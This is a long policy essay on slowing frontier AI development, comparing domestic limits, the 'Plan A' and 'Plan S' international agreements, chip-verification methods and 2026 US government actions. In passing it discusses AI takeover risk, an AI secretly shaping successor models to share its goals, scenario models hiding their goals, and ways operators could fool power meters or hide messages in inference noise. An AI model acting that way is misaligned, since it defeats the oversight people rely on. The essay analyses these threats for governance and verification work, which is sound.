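The third rule limits which models can help with AI research, rather than limiting compute. A company could use a model for this research only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier. By the time a model was helping to build its successors, outsiders would probably have been using it for months and might have discovered its faults. The rule would also delay when an AI could secretly shape the next model to share its goals.

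This rule should appeal to some sceptics. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI won't suddenly accelerate, companies lose little by using slightly older models. If they are wrong, the rule slows progress most when it is fastest. But to enforce the rule, auditors would have to decide whether a model was doing AI research or ordinary programming. If safety work were exempt, companies could also evade the rule by labelling other research as safety work.

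Anthropic has adopted a much weaker version. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). If a company produced a new frontier model every six months, a 14-day wait would cover about 8 per cent of the time before the next model arrived, while a nine-month wait would continue past its arrival.

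The AI Futures Project prefers a rule that caps risk. Several outside organisations would each estimate the chance that a company's work over the coming period will lead to an irreversible AI takeover, and the company would have to keep the weighted average below a limit. The project's example starts from a 75 per cent chance of takeover at full speed. It thinks a good system could reduce this to about 40 per cent while America stayed ahead of China. With three leading companies, the 40 per cent figure would allow each a risk of roughly 1 per cent a month.

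That ceiling depends on how long the dangerous period is assumed to last. If three companies each run a 1 per cent risk each month for 18 months, and the risks are independent, the combined risk is 1 − 0.99⁵⁴, or about 42 per cent. If slowing down extended the period to 30 months, the same ceiling would allow a combined risk of about 60 per cent, and the regulator would have to cut the monthly limit to about 0.6 per cent to get back to 40. The project admits that even its target is enormously high. Aviation regulators, by comparison, allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

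A risk ceiling has the advantage of rewarding companies for becoming safer as well as for waiting. A company could stay under the limit by choosing a less efficient design that people can understand, or by withdrawing a model it caught misbehaving. The compute shares would treat that company like a reckless one. They would also slow progress mostly at lower levels of capability, whereas the project would rather have the extra time near the end, when AI is more dangerous but also more helpful to safety researchers.

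But a risk estimate is hard to disprove. Companies would press the assessors for lower numbers, and a government could press for higher ones to punish a company it disliked. METR already examines several companies, but its reports don't put a number on the risk. Compute shares are cruder, but an auditor can check them, and bribery would be easier to detect, so they are probably the better choice for a government starting with little expertise.

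The project's staff agree on imposing strict limits once AI can fully automate coding, which their individual median forecasts place between 2027 and 2030. They disagree about whether to impose such limits now. All of them would begin with trials, especially of a safety share between 5 and 20 per cent, because if a government waited until everyone agreed that AI had automated coding, AI might already have advanced further.

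### Whether slowing America slows China

Ordinary safety rules would make little difference to the race with China. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts their effect at perhaps 1 or 2 per cent. The rules above are meant to slow American companies much more than that, so the objection that China would overtake the US deserves a proper answer.

The AI Futures Project argues that Chinese companies depend on American models and methods. It puts the American lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped completely. These figures imply that without new American work to copy, China would progress at a third to two-thirds of its present speed.

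How long the American lead would last depends heavily on that estimate. Suppose America is six months ahead and a law halves the speed of its research. China would catch up in one year if it kept its present pace, or in three years if it slowed to two-thirds of that pace.

There is good evidence that Chinese companies copy American models, as Anthropic's paper on 2028 describes. But they wouldn't necessarily slow down as soon as American companies did. The pause and the 70 per cent rule both keep the best American models on sale, so Chinese developers could go on copying them until they had nearly caught up and had no better models to imitate. Smuggled chips and rented foreign datacentres would help them just as much as before. The claim that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones is therefore more convincing about China overtaking America than about China catching up.

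The risk of theft strengthens the case for slowing down. American companies can't yet keep out a determined government, so if they race to build superhuman AI, China may steal it soon afterwards. Slowing down might give them a larger lead when it mattered most, but only if they used the time to improve their security. Anthropic says that its delay helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, which suggests that the time was useful and that there was a lot to fix.

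The AI Futures Project says America could speed up again if China got too close. But Washington would have to notice in time, and Chinese companies might keep their best models to themselves. A large training run also takes months. Amodei supports slowing down but rejects a complete stop, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he combines limits on American companies with continued export controls on China.

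The AI Futures Project expects slowing down at home to gain at most a year or so, even on its own optimistic view of China's dependence. It thinks an agreement with China could gain years, possibly decades.

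## The case for slowing or halting by agreement with China

Plan A (the verified slowdown) and Plan S (the halt) both begin with an American president asking China to stop racing. If China agrees and each country can check on the other, neither has to fear that its rival will use a pause to overtake it. Lifland estimates, as Hamamoto reports, that Plan A would stretch the time between AI that automates coding and AI capable of taking over to about six years, compared with a year and a half under domestic regulation.

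In late 2026 the two governments were far from any such deal. They had agreed in September to start a dialogue about superintelligence (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

### The first year of Plan A

In *AI 2040*, the new president declares in 2029 that "this mad race toward superintelligence must end" and proposes international cooperation. China accepts, partly because its leaders fear what America might do to them if it reached superintelligence first. Neither government trusts the other, so the agreement has to work even if both try to cheat.

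The case for an agreement starts with hardware, which is much harder to hide than software. A program can cross a border in seconds, but training a leading model takes huge numbers of specialised chips in buildings large enough to see from space. A handful of factories, mostly in Taiwan, South Korea, the US and China, make new AI chips, and one Dutch company makes the machines that print the most advanced ones.

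In the scenario, the owners of large datacentres and their suppliers, including the chip factories, publicly declare their big purchases and sales. The first to declare are companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents (each the computing power of one Nvidia H100), at a cost of about $100 million. Hamamoto reports that within a year the count includes every company with more than 0.001 per cent of the world's compute, or about 2,800 H100-equivalents, worth roughly $18 million.

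Analysts from many countries study the lists, and each side sends inspectors to the other's infrastructure. They can't trace about 1 per cent of sales to a final location, mostly because smugglers kept no records of their customers or because the owners have retired the chips. Half of this missing compute later turns up in datacentres visible on satellite images. Both governments offer cash and legal amnesty to anyone who comes forward with the rest.

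In the scenario, by the end of 2029 each government is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1 per cent of AI compute. Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's introduction to the plan that the two countries could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips, leaving 1.5 per cent. The two figures may not be comparable, because Alexander applies his to each country's own chips, whereas the scenario's seems to be a share of the world's compute.

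One per cent of the world's chips would be more than four times as many as 1.5 per cent of China's. The declaration threshold implies a world total of about 280 million H100-equivalents, so 1 per cent would be about 2.8 million. If China owned 15 per cent of the total, roughly its share in 2025, then 1.5 per cent of its chips would be about 600,000.

The number of chips matters because it determines how fast a secret project could work. In one branch of *AI 2040*, a covert Chinese project has roughly 500,000 H100-equivalents, while the world had been using about 100 million for AI research. With a 200th of that compute, by Kokotajlo's rule of thumb, the project would need about 14 years to make one year's progress at the world's earlier pace. With 2.8 million chips, it would need only about six. The scenario's writers disagreed about covert projects, and *Additional research for Plan A* calls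 their uncertainty substantial.

While the count goes on, companies stop all new training runs. They can keep running existing models, so customers keep the services they already have. The US and China fit each other's datacentres with devices that check that no new training is happening. Other countries then join, and by the end of the year most of the world belongs to a group called the Consortium. Alexander describes the later members as observers without much of a vote. They follow the rules in return for datacentres, access to AI and a share of the wealth it creates.

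### Four principles for restarting research

In 2030 the Consortium lets research restart under four principles. One of them, "Buy Time", is to slow down whenever members need more time to be highly confident of safety. The aim is to prevent an intelligence explosion from starting before anyone knows how to tell whether an AI is trustworthy. Larsen told Axios that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

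"Total Research Transparency" requires companies to publish almost all their AI research, but people's use of AI stays private. This should make it very hard for a company or government to secretly train an AI to be loyal to it, and let rivals and auditors spot dangerous work early. Companies don't publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who has them can strip out the safeguards, and a covert project could use them to start an intelligence explosion. In the default timeline described in *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, only two months separate AI that beats the top experts in every field from superintelligence.

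"Diffuse AI Broadly" is meant to stop a few companies or one government from controlling the most powerful AI. Public algorithms and slower progress let dozens of companies in many countries catch up with the leaders. The members also divide up compute and robots, with 35 per cent for the US, 20 per cent for China and 45 per cent for everyone else. The US, which had about 75 per cent of the world's AI compute in 2025, gives up much of its advantage, but the total grows so much that it still ends up with far more chips than before.

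"Reversibility" is supposed to keep mistakes correctable. The Consortium tries to improve AI through bigger training runs rather than better algorithms, because a government can switch off a datacentre but can't make people forget an algorithm. Reversibility is also why each country builds its new datacentres where its rival could quickly seize them, with China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, America and Canada would move to take the Chinese datacentres, and China would destroy its chips rather than lose them. The reverse would happen in Mongolia. *AI 2040* calls this mutually assured compute destruction.

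The threat is drastic, and the essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the two countries have no agreed way to settle a dispute before acting on the threat. In comments that Mowshowitz collected, Kyle Corbitt says he can't see Canadian voters letting China build thousands of datacentres, especially if the reason is that Canada is a soft target.

Publishing research also makes it harder to keep progress reversible, because nobody can unpublish an algorithm and a covert project can read it too. *AI 2040* answers that companies will have less reason to look for better algorithms once they can't keep them secret, and that regulators will steer them towards improvements that are hard to copy. But researchers like to publish, and the first company to use a discovery still benefits. According to a comment under the AI Futures Project's announcement, Romeo Dean, who led the scenario's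 verification research, conceded on a podcast that the plan would have to rely mostly on regulation here.

Another commenter there wrote a short story about how regulation could fail. An Indian company publishes a vague paper about a dataset that makes its AI smoother to use. Academics suspect that the dataset has also made the AI smarter, and they write to an American agency with 200 employees, which is already handling complaints about bias, persuasion and an ocean datacentre that harms fish. By the time American and Indian officials have discussed the paper, European and American companies have probably copied the technique. The commenter doubted that governments could slow algorithmic progress more than twofold through such regulation. The story is the kind of scenario scrutiny the project asks for, and the failure it describes is plausible.

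If the regulators succeed, AI and the economy keep growing quickly after 2029. Output rises by about 50 per cent in 2032, and by 2034 the world has 60 billion H100-equivalents. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor. In 2035 AI matches the top human experts in every field, and the Consortium stops making it more capable. For the next five years, people keep these AIs in guarded datacentres, have AIs from other companies watch them, and use them for alignment research. A careful advance towards superintelligence begins in 2040.

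### Plan S and the reasons to halt

In Plan S, the president says "We do not need to build god" and seeks a global moratorium, which China accepts. Governments track down chips and stop large training runs, as in Plan A. Datacentres use the freed chips to run existing models, which roughly doubles the amount of AI available to the public. By the end of 2030 the agreement covers 99 per cent of the world's AI compute and every advanced chip factory.

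Governments also ban research into better algorithms. Covert projects appear in many places, but computer scientists come to shun AI research much as biologists shun human cloning, and talented people leave the field. Progress slows to a tenth of its previous speed or less.

The AI Futures Project recommends Plan A but says Plan S might be better. A halt is simpler, so well-meaning regulators without much expertise are less likely to botch it. Under Plan A, they have to decide repeatedly whether a more capable AI would be safe, and one wrong decision could cause a disaster.

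The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues more strongly for a halt. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), proposes a coalition led by the US and China that would limit how much computation anyone could use to train a model and restrict dangerous research, while people kept access to safe applications. MIRI thinks humanity could probably survive AI-assisted surveillance and propaganda, terrible as they might be, but could never undo a permanent loss of control to AI. It therefore wants development to wait until it can proceed safely.

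Aaron Scher of MIRI wants to stop AI development now or soon, rather than wait until AI is nearly dangerous, because he says nobody knows where that point is. In his talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) adds that researchers may need a long time to solve alignment, while a plan to race ahead of China first might leave them only a couple of months.

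Nate Soares, also of MIRI, calls Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen. But in comments Mowshowitz quotes, he predicts that people doing alignment research with AI's help will probably converge on wrong answers. He thinks the honest answer is likely that nobody can safely reach superintelligence with anything like modern methods, and he expects that people probably wouldn't listen to it. Guarding datacentres does little to prevent this danger, because people can act on the AIs' bad advice even if the AIs never escape.

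A halt would restrict freedom as well as sacrifice progress. Ramez Naam, a critic of *AI 2040* who considers runaway AI a made-up threat, argues that even Plan A violates the spirit of the First and Fourth Amendments, which protect free speech and limit government searches. The objection is stronger against Plan S because it bans some research, while Plan A mostly requires companies to publish theirs.

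### What happens if the deal breaks down

The AI Futures Project prefers Plan A mainly because it expects even a well-run halt to collapse within a decade or so and the race to start again. If that expectation is right, a president has to judge which plan would leave the world in a better position when the race resumed.

Over a ten-year agreement, Plan S would slow AI progress to a tenth of its old speed, allowing about one ordinary year of progress. In *AI 2040*'s default timeline, roughly that much progress separates the inauguration in January 2029 from AI that automates coding. Anyone who then raced could reach superintelligence in about another year. Safety researchers would have had a decade to think, but only weaker models to study and to help them.

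Under Plan A, people would be better prepared for a race to superintelligence because they would have worked for several years with AI as good as the best human experts. But the race would be much shorter and might take two months or less, because countries would start with that AI and more than 200 times as much compute as in 2029.

Tom Davidson, an AI researcher, calls this the problem of "dry tinder". According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, Larsen has answered that building so many datacentres makes sense if three conditions hold: covert projects are a serious enough threat to justify advancing quickly, verification is reliable, and the two countries would destroy the chips if the deal failed. The last condition is the hardest to test in advance. If a government kept its chips, the collapse of Plan A could be more dangerous than the collapse of Plan S.

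The choice also depends on how much capable models help with safety. If they help a lot and the deal is fragile, Plan A is the better use of the time. If the deal is durable, or if Soares is right that the research would mislead people, the case for Plan S is stronger. If the deal is fragile and the research misleads people, neither plan is likely to end well, but Plan S would leave governments more time to negotiate again.

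Even a successful halt would become harder to enforce. Alexander points out that chips and algorithms improve every year, and that inspectors couldn't find every dangerous project once a university-sized computer was enough for one. He also worries about nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which could strike while the world waits for AI that might help prevent them. He thinks a delay should last decades at most.

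People who want a longer halt hope to use it for more than alignment research. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement hoped that in a hundred years the great powers might be as friendly as France and Germany are now. Another wanted to wait for technology that makes people more intelligent, so that wiser people could decide what to do about AI. The project replied that raising a whole population's intelligence very far would take at least 40 years, and that smarter people might build superintelligence faster.

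### Limiting chips instead of algorithms

Plan A lets the world build far more chips but tries to hold back algorithms. Under a variant called Plan A*, governments tightly restrict the supply of chips instead. Researchers can keep looking for better algorithms, but they find them more slowly because they have fewer chips for experiments. A contributor to *AI 2040* who suggested this variant thought it could often gain 15 to 30 years on its own. By Kokotajlo's rule of thumb, researchers with a hundredth of the compute would work at about a tenth of the speed. Officials also wouldn't have to judge whether an Indian company's paper was too vague.

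Plan A* would fail if somebody discovered an algorithm that could produce superintelligence on modest hardware. One commenter expects researchers to find and publish one, so wants governments to restrict the spread of new ideas about AI. Another estimates that about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on a lot of compute, which would make the discovery less likely if chips were scarce. Secrecy wouldn't necessarily help, because if only American and Chinese officials knew about such an algorithm, each government could use it without the other finding out.

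A more extreme proposal in the same discussion would dismantle the supply chain. The US, its allies and China would destroy many of their AI chips, the factories that make them and the machines that equip the factories, and would disperse the engineers. The proposer estimated that if the agreement later collapsed, the race would take 10 to 20 years to restart, and governments could use that time to revive the deal.

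The AI Futures Project replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but worried that a country could secretly keep 100,000 chips. Under Plan A, that country's AI project would be tiny compared with everyone else's. In a world without other advanced AI, it could improve its algorithms tenfold or a hundredfold by 2040 and come within a few years of automating AI research.

The proposer wasn't persuaded, arguing that spies would probably find the secret project, its chips would wear out after about five years, and its AI would have few robots or datacentres to take over. Under Plan A, a secret AI that outsmarted everyone else's would have an automated economy to take over. Both arguments are reasonable, and which is right depends on how much a superintelligence could do from a single building.

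### What inspectors could check in late 2026

Every version of the agreement needs verification. NIPP (2026), an American security think tank, thinks it is a category error to apply arms control to AI, because arms control works by counting weapons and capping their number, whereas AI is a general-purpose capability that depends on compute, factories, talent and energy. That is a fair warning about the limits of inspection, but inspectors can at least count chips and factories.

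They would also need to know what the chips were doing, preferably without seeing a company's secrets or its customers' conversations. Some methods for this are much more developed than others.

| Method | What it could show | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sales records, satellite images and inspections | Where large datacentres are and how many chips they hold | Usable once both governments allow access |
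| Power meters | Whether chips that are supposed to be running a model are training one | A working detector, with a known weakness |
| Network taps and recomputation | Whether chips ran the model their owner declared | Designs and small pilots |
| Cryptographic proofs of running a model | The same, with less need to reveal secrets | Much faster methods, still under development |
| Proof of how a company trained a model | Whether training followed the agreed code and data | No working method for the largest models |

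Power meters can detect AI training because chips that train a model together usually compute and exchange results in step, so their electricity use has a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that a meter outside the chips can detect training even when the operator hides it among ordinary requests to a model. An operator can weaken the detector by varying how much real work the chips do in each round.

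A network tap copies the data that enters and leaves a group of chips, and the inspectors keep a record that the operator can't alter. They choose some entries at random and run the same inputs through the declared model on separate computers. If the outputs match, the chips did what their owner declared. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper for MIRI (Cankaya, 2026), proposes that each side supply computers it trusts and that they compare results.

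A relatively small number of random checks can be enough to detect false entries. If 1 per cent of the entries are false and inspectors test 500, the chance that they catch at least one is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99 per cent. A cheat could still hide activity in the gaps between the records, so the details of the hardware matter.

AI chips carry out many approximate calculations at once, so the same model may give slightly different answers to the same question. An operator could blame this noise when a check finds a mismatch, or hide messages in it. Statistical checks can limit the hidden messages but can't eliminate them. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) describes a way to reproduce the outputs exactly.

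The taps are less advanced. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) offers a schematic design for a device that both countries could trust. Manufacturers would still have to mass-produce taps that can handle a datacentre's traffic, which Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* lists as an unresolved problem. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by the engineering firm Amodo, describes two trials in mid-2026. Amodo was building a pilot on one rack of Nvidia H200s, and the start-up Lucid Computing had a test site where a government-funded team tried to defeat the checks.

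*AI 2040* also suggests a cruder method, removing the fast network that connects racks of chips during training and limiting the speed of the remaining one. Running a model needs much less communication than training one. At 10 megabytes a second, a rack would take about 28 hours to send one full update for a trillion-parameter model, assuming one byte per parameter, and an ordinary training run needs many thousands. But newer training methods need far less communication, and nobody knows how well they would work across thousands of racks.

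Inspectors could also wipe the chips' memory regularly, so that an operator couldn't build up a new model piece by piece. In an early test, engineers took about a day to wipe one rack and seem to have left more than 100 terabytes untouched.

Cryptography could eventually let a company prove which model it ran without handing over the model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes proofs that take milliseconds rather than minutes, but they don't cover training. Wang, who has proposed a design for checking training, writes that no technical method for doing so exists yet and that regulators depend on companies' own reports.

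This gap matters more for Plan A than for Plan S. In 2029, inspectors under either plan have to confirm only that chips are running existing models, which the pilots are trying to do. When research restarts under Plan A in 2030, inspectors also have to check how companies train new models. Public research would help, since outsiders could compare a company's published methods with its results, but they couldn't prove that the company had published everything.

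Under Plan S, large training runs remain illegal, so inspectors never have to tell permitted runs from forbidden ones. But they must also enforce the ban on research, and Scher acknowledges that harmless AI work is hard to distinguish from dangerous work. Power meters can't detect someone developing an algorithm on paper, so governments would need whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to find banned research, as they would to find hidden datacentres.

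In November 2026, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examined what the two countries could learn from past cooperation on verification. Technical work was also growing, and more than 100 researchers and engineers attended a workshop on the subject in May (*AViD Workshop 2026*, 2026). Alexander estimated in July that the monitoring technology would be ready in one to two years. On that estimate it could be ready before January 2029, but installing it in the world's datacentres would take longer. If it were late, a president could still begin by using inspectors, disconnecting cables and leaving chips idle, but customers would have less AI to use until the devices arrived.

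## Who in Washington would make the choice

Plans A, B, S and C+ all require someone in the US government to give AI companies orders they will obey. *AI 2027* and *AI 2040* assume the president will do this, alone or with a small group, while Congress, the courts and the states have little influence. The government's dealings with AI companies in 2026 give some evidence of how realistic this assumption is.

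### The president

In *AI 2027*, the President has great influence over OpenBrain, but a committee votes on Agent-4. *AI 2040* leaves the main decision to a new president. In Astral Codex Ten's account, several "Mythos moments" convince the government that the race is out of control, and a "wise statesman president" then proposes joint regulation to China.

A Mythos moment already happened in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, had powerful hacking abilities. The White House had promised not to interfere with the industry, but by May it had drafted an executive order on advanced AI. It postponed a signing ceremony planned for 21 May over concerns that the order could make America less competitive, and the final version cut the government's review of new models from 90 days to 30, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review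 of AI Models*.

Trump signed the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. Under it, developers can choose to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. One clause bars the use of this framework as authority for mandatory licensing.

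Trump opposed regulation, but one alarming model led him to support a voluntary month of testing. His position in September was still "full speed ahead", according to Oliphant (2026), in *As Washington freaks out over AI, Trump declares full speed ahead*. The president in 2029 will be somebody else and may have seen several more alarming models, but *AI 2040* calls for that president to go much further than Trump did.

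### The agencies

Government departments mostly carry out the President's wishes in *AI 2027*. They vet staff, guard secrets and draw up plans for strikes on Chinese datacentres. In 2026, agencies made some important decisions themselves.

Trump's order lets the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models the framework covers, based on a classified test of their hacking abilities. The Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency design the framework. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which already had agreements to examine new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, has only a consulting role.

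On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used a different power to tell Anthropic by letter to stop all foreigners, including its own foreign employees, from using Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

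David Sacks said a trusted partner had found a way round Fable's safeguards that could help someone build a cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or pull the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the technique had uncovered only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. It said the government had offered only verbal evidence.

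Commerce later allowed a release to specific trusted partners, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day, as Xinhua reported in *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026).

OpenAI complied with a government request without needing a letter, and on 26 June released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. The company said it did not think this process "should become the long-term default" (RANE, 2026). About two weeks later the administration approved a broad launch.

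These interventions all concerned who could use a model. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain keeps its most dangerous models in-house, so the 30-day review might never begin, because no release is planned. The test also looks for hacking ability, so the government could miss that a model was automating AI research or hiding its goals. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a shift in federal policy from AI safety, such as giving AI human values, towards protection from threats such as cyberattacks.

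The framework also leaves out open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). A president who wanted to slow AI research, rather than delay a product, would have to create most of the institutions and procedures needed to do it.

### Congress

In *AI 2027*, Congress sends subpoenas and approves a few payments to workers. In *AI 2040*, it passes a transparency law that changes little. Neither scenario gives Congress the deciding role, and its record up to the autumn of 2026 gives little reason to doubt that portrayal. Oliphant judged that the average member probably had little idea what was happening as new models appeared. One bill, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, would require testing of certain models before companies deploy them. By August it had been introduced but had gone no further, according to Steptoe (2026).

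Members of both parties proposed laws. In June, Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* discussed a bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. In July, after the OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, as DW reported in *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026).

Anthropic wrote its own bill, which Politico published on 16 October. The draft would override some state laws and let the government block a model only by showing a court that there was an imminent risk of catastrophe. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress, and Anthropic promised to rewrite the wording on state laws, as The Next Web (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

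Commerce could hardly have met that standard in June if Anthropic's account of the evidence is right. The government in *AI 2027* would struggle to meet it too, since the evidence against Agent-4 is circumstantial. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the think tank Center for American Progress suggests giving the president a clear power to restrict a model temporarily. The government would have to disclose what it had done, companies could go to court, and Congress might be able to overrule it. This seems better suited to an emergency because the president could restrict a model before the case is argued. But it also gives a president more room to punish a company he dislikes.

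Marsh, whose guest post explained the plans' letter names, argues for a joint congressional committee on advanced AI. Congress had a similar committee for nuclear weapons and power from 1946 to 1977. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy included members of both chambers, saw secret information and drafted the laws on the subject. An AI committee with security clearances could examine the NSA's classified test and question company leaders in private. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain tells nobody in Congress about Agent-2 in January. If members had known then, they would have had nine months to prepare for the vote on Agent-4.

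A joint committee could write one bill for both chambers, which might save time, but it couldn't order a company to stop. Its members might also become too close to the industry, as critics said of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy.

Even a president who acts without Congress will need it to provide money. Trump's order relies on existing budgets, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the new AI cybersecurity clearinghouse. Plan A would cost far more because it needs inspectors and a crash programme to develop verification technology. A formal treaty with China would also need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. A president could sign an executive agreement instead, but the next president could usually withdraw from it just as easily.

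### Existing powers and the courts

A president can pressure AI companies in several ways without a new law, but none fits the scenarios' plans very well.

| Power | What a president might do with it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Make a company withdraw a model | Americans can keep developing it, and online use may not count as an export |
| Defense Production Act | Put defence work first in datacentres and redirect chips | No clear power to take over a company |
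| Sanctions law | Restrict foreigners' dealings with a company | Congress exempted "informational materials" |
| Government contracts | Demand testing, security or a say in how a company uses its models | A company can turn the contract down |
| Owning shares | Vote on a company's management and mergers | Needs money or the owners' consent |

Slowing or directing a company looks easier than merging several. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's rivals don't sue when the President uses the Defense Production Act against them. Real companies might, and they could cite the 1952 case in which the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the country's steel mills during the Korean War because Congress hadn't authorised it. A president could perhaps redirect chips under the act, but Plan B also needs the companies' researchers, who can resign.

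Buying stakes in the major AI companies could be a simpler way for the government to gain influence over them. Senior officials had reportedly discussed doing so by early June 2026, and Sam Altman floated the idea of OpenAI giving the government shares voluntarily, according to Transformer. A government that owned part of every leading company could arrange a merger more easily, but it would also profit from racing.

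The June export controls show how uncertain these powers are. Commerce can send a company a private letter saying it needs a licence, without first asking for public comment, and had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict chip exports to China, according to an article in Just Security, a law and policy journal. It can also treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the US as an export to that person's home country. But Fable's users only get answers to their questions and never see the model's weights or code.

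Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat that exchange as a release of technology. Commerce has classed cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and has said that potential access to a technology isn't a release. Commerce could answer that distillation lets a rival copy much of a model's ability. The essay responds that programmers can also, with difficulty, work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet the rules don't treat giving a foreigner the finished program as an export.

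Another weakness of the letter was that it cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, but covered foreigners from every country. Rozenshtein thought the legal framework at least plausible on its face, because the definition of technology might be broad enough to include dangerous answers, such as help with a cyberattack. But he doubted that simply using a model from abroad was an export. If it were, the House would have had little reason to vote in January for a bill extending the controls to remote access.

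The company Legion Legaltech challenged the directive in federal court on 23 June. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so a judge had little time to test them. In a scenario where a few weeks decide the outcome, an order that a court would eventually strike down could still have its intended effect. But a judge can also suspend an order within days while a case goes on, which would let an AI company continue just when the president most wanted it to stop.

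Lasting limits are more exposed to legal challenge. According to another article in Just Security, courts would immediately frustrate any permit system that had no plausible basis in a statute. Limits on open models raise further problems because publishing a model's weights may count as speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers that question unsettled but thinks any licensing system for weights should include free-speech protections. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that recent Supreme Court rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open models.

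The courts would be a bigger obstacle to some plans than to others. Companies would have many orders to challenge under Plan C+ but hardly any under Plan D, and Plan S bans research that scientists could defend as free speech. The scenarios leave out lawsuits, which makes slowing down look easier than it would be but barely affects how they describe racing.

### The states

State governments have no say in the main decision in either scenario, but by late 2026 they had written more binding rules for frontier AI than Congress had. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks, protects whistleblowers and gives companies 15 days to report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report them, as The Paypers explains in *New York RAISE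 Act* (2026). Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

These laws might change what happens before a decision. If the evidence in the leaked memo about Agent-4 counted as an incident, OpenBrain would have to report it to New York within three days, and an employee who spoke up would have some legal protection in California. The Illinois audits should also give the president who takes office in January 2029 up to a year of outside findings.

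The penalties are small, though. New York's fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, which is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company the law covers. A developer in a close race might decide to break the law and pay the fine.

Washington has also tried to override state AI laws. LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* (2025) describes a last-minute attempt by congressional Republicans in November 2025 to add a provision doing so to the annual defence bill. An executive order then required the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state AI laws by 11 March 2026, according to Jenner & Block's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*. Bloomberg Government reported that the White House published a framework for overriding them that March. If Congress replaces the state laws with a weaker federal one, the president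 in 2029 could know less about AI companies than the states would have required them to reveal.

### The companies

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's leaders share the decision with officials, while *AI 2040* expects the companies to oppose Plan A. AI companies' behaviour in 2026 fits the *AI 2027* picture better. Trump's order lets developers help design the testing framework and help choose which trusted partners see a new model early. Anthropic obeyed a directive it considered wrong, and OpenAI delayed a launch after a request.

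Neither company objected to government power in general. Anthropic said in its statement that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process based in statute. By the end of June, some people in the industry even longed for Biden-style regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), which cites Politico.

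But both disputes ended in weeks, and the companies could expect to sell their models again. A president who asked them to stop improving those models for years, or to publish almost all their research as Plan A requires, would be asking for much more. Anthropic's draft bill, which sets a high bar for blocking a model, may be a better guide than these disputes to how a company would bargain over such a request.

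### Fast action and unstable rules

One reading of the events of June is that the executive branch can act as fast as the scenarios require. A single letter took two leading models off the market in an evening, and OpenAI limited its next release without receiving a letter. This is good evidence for the claim in *AI 2027* that only the executive branch can stop a company quickly.

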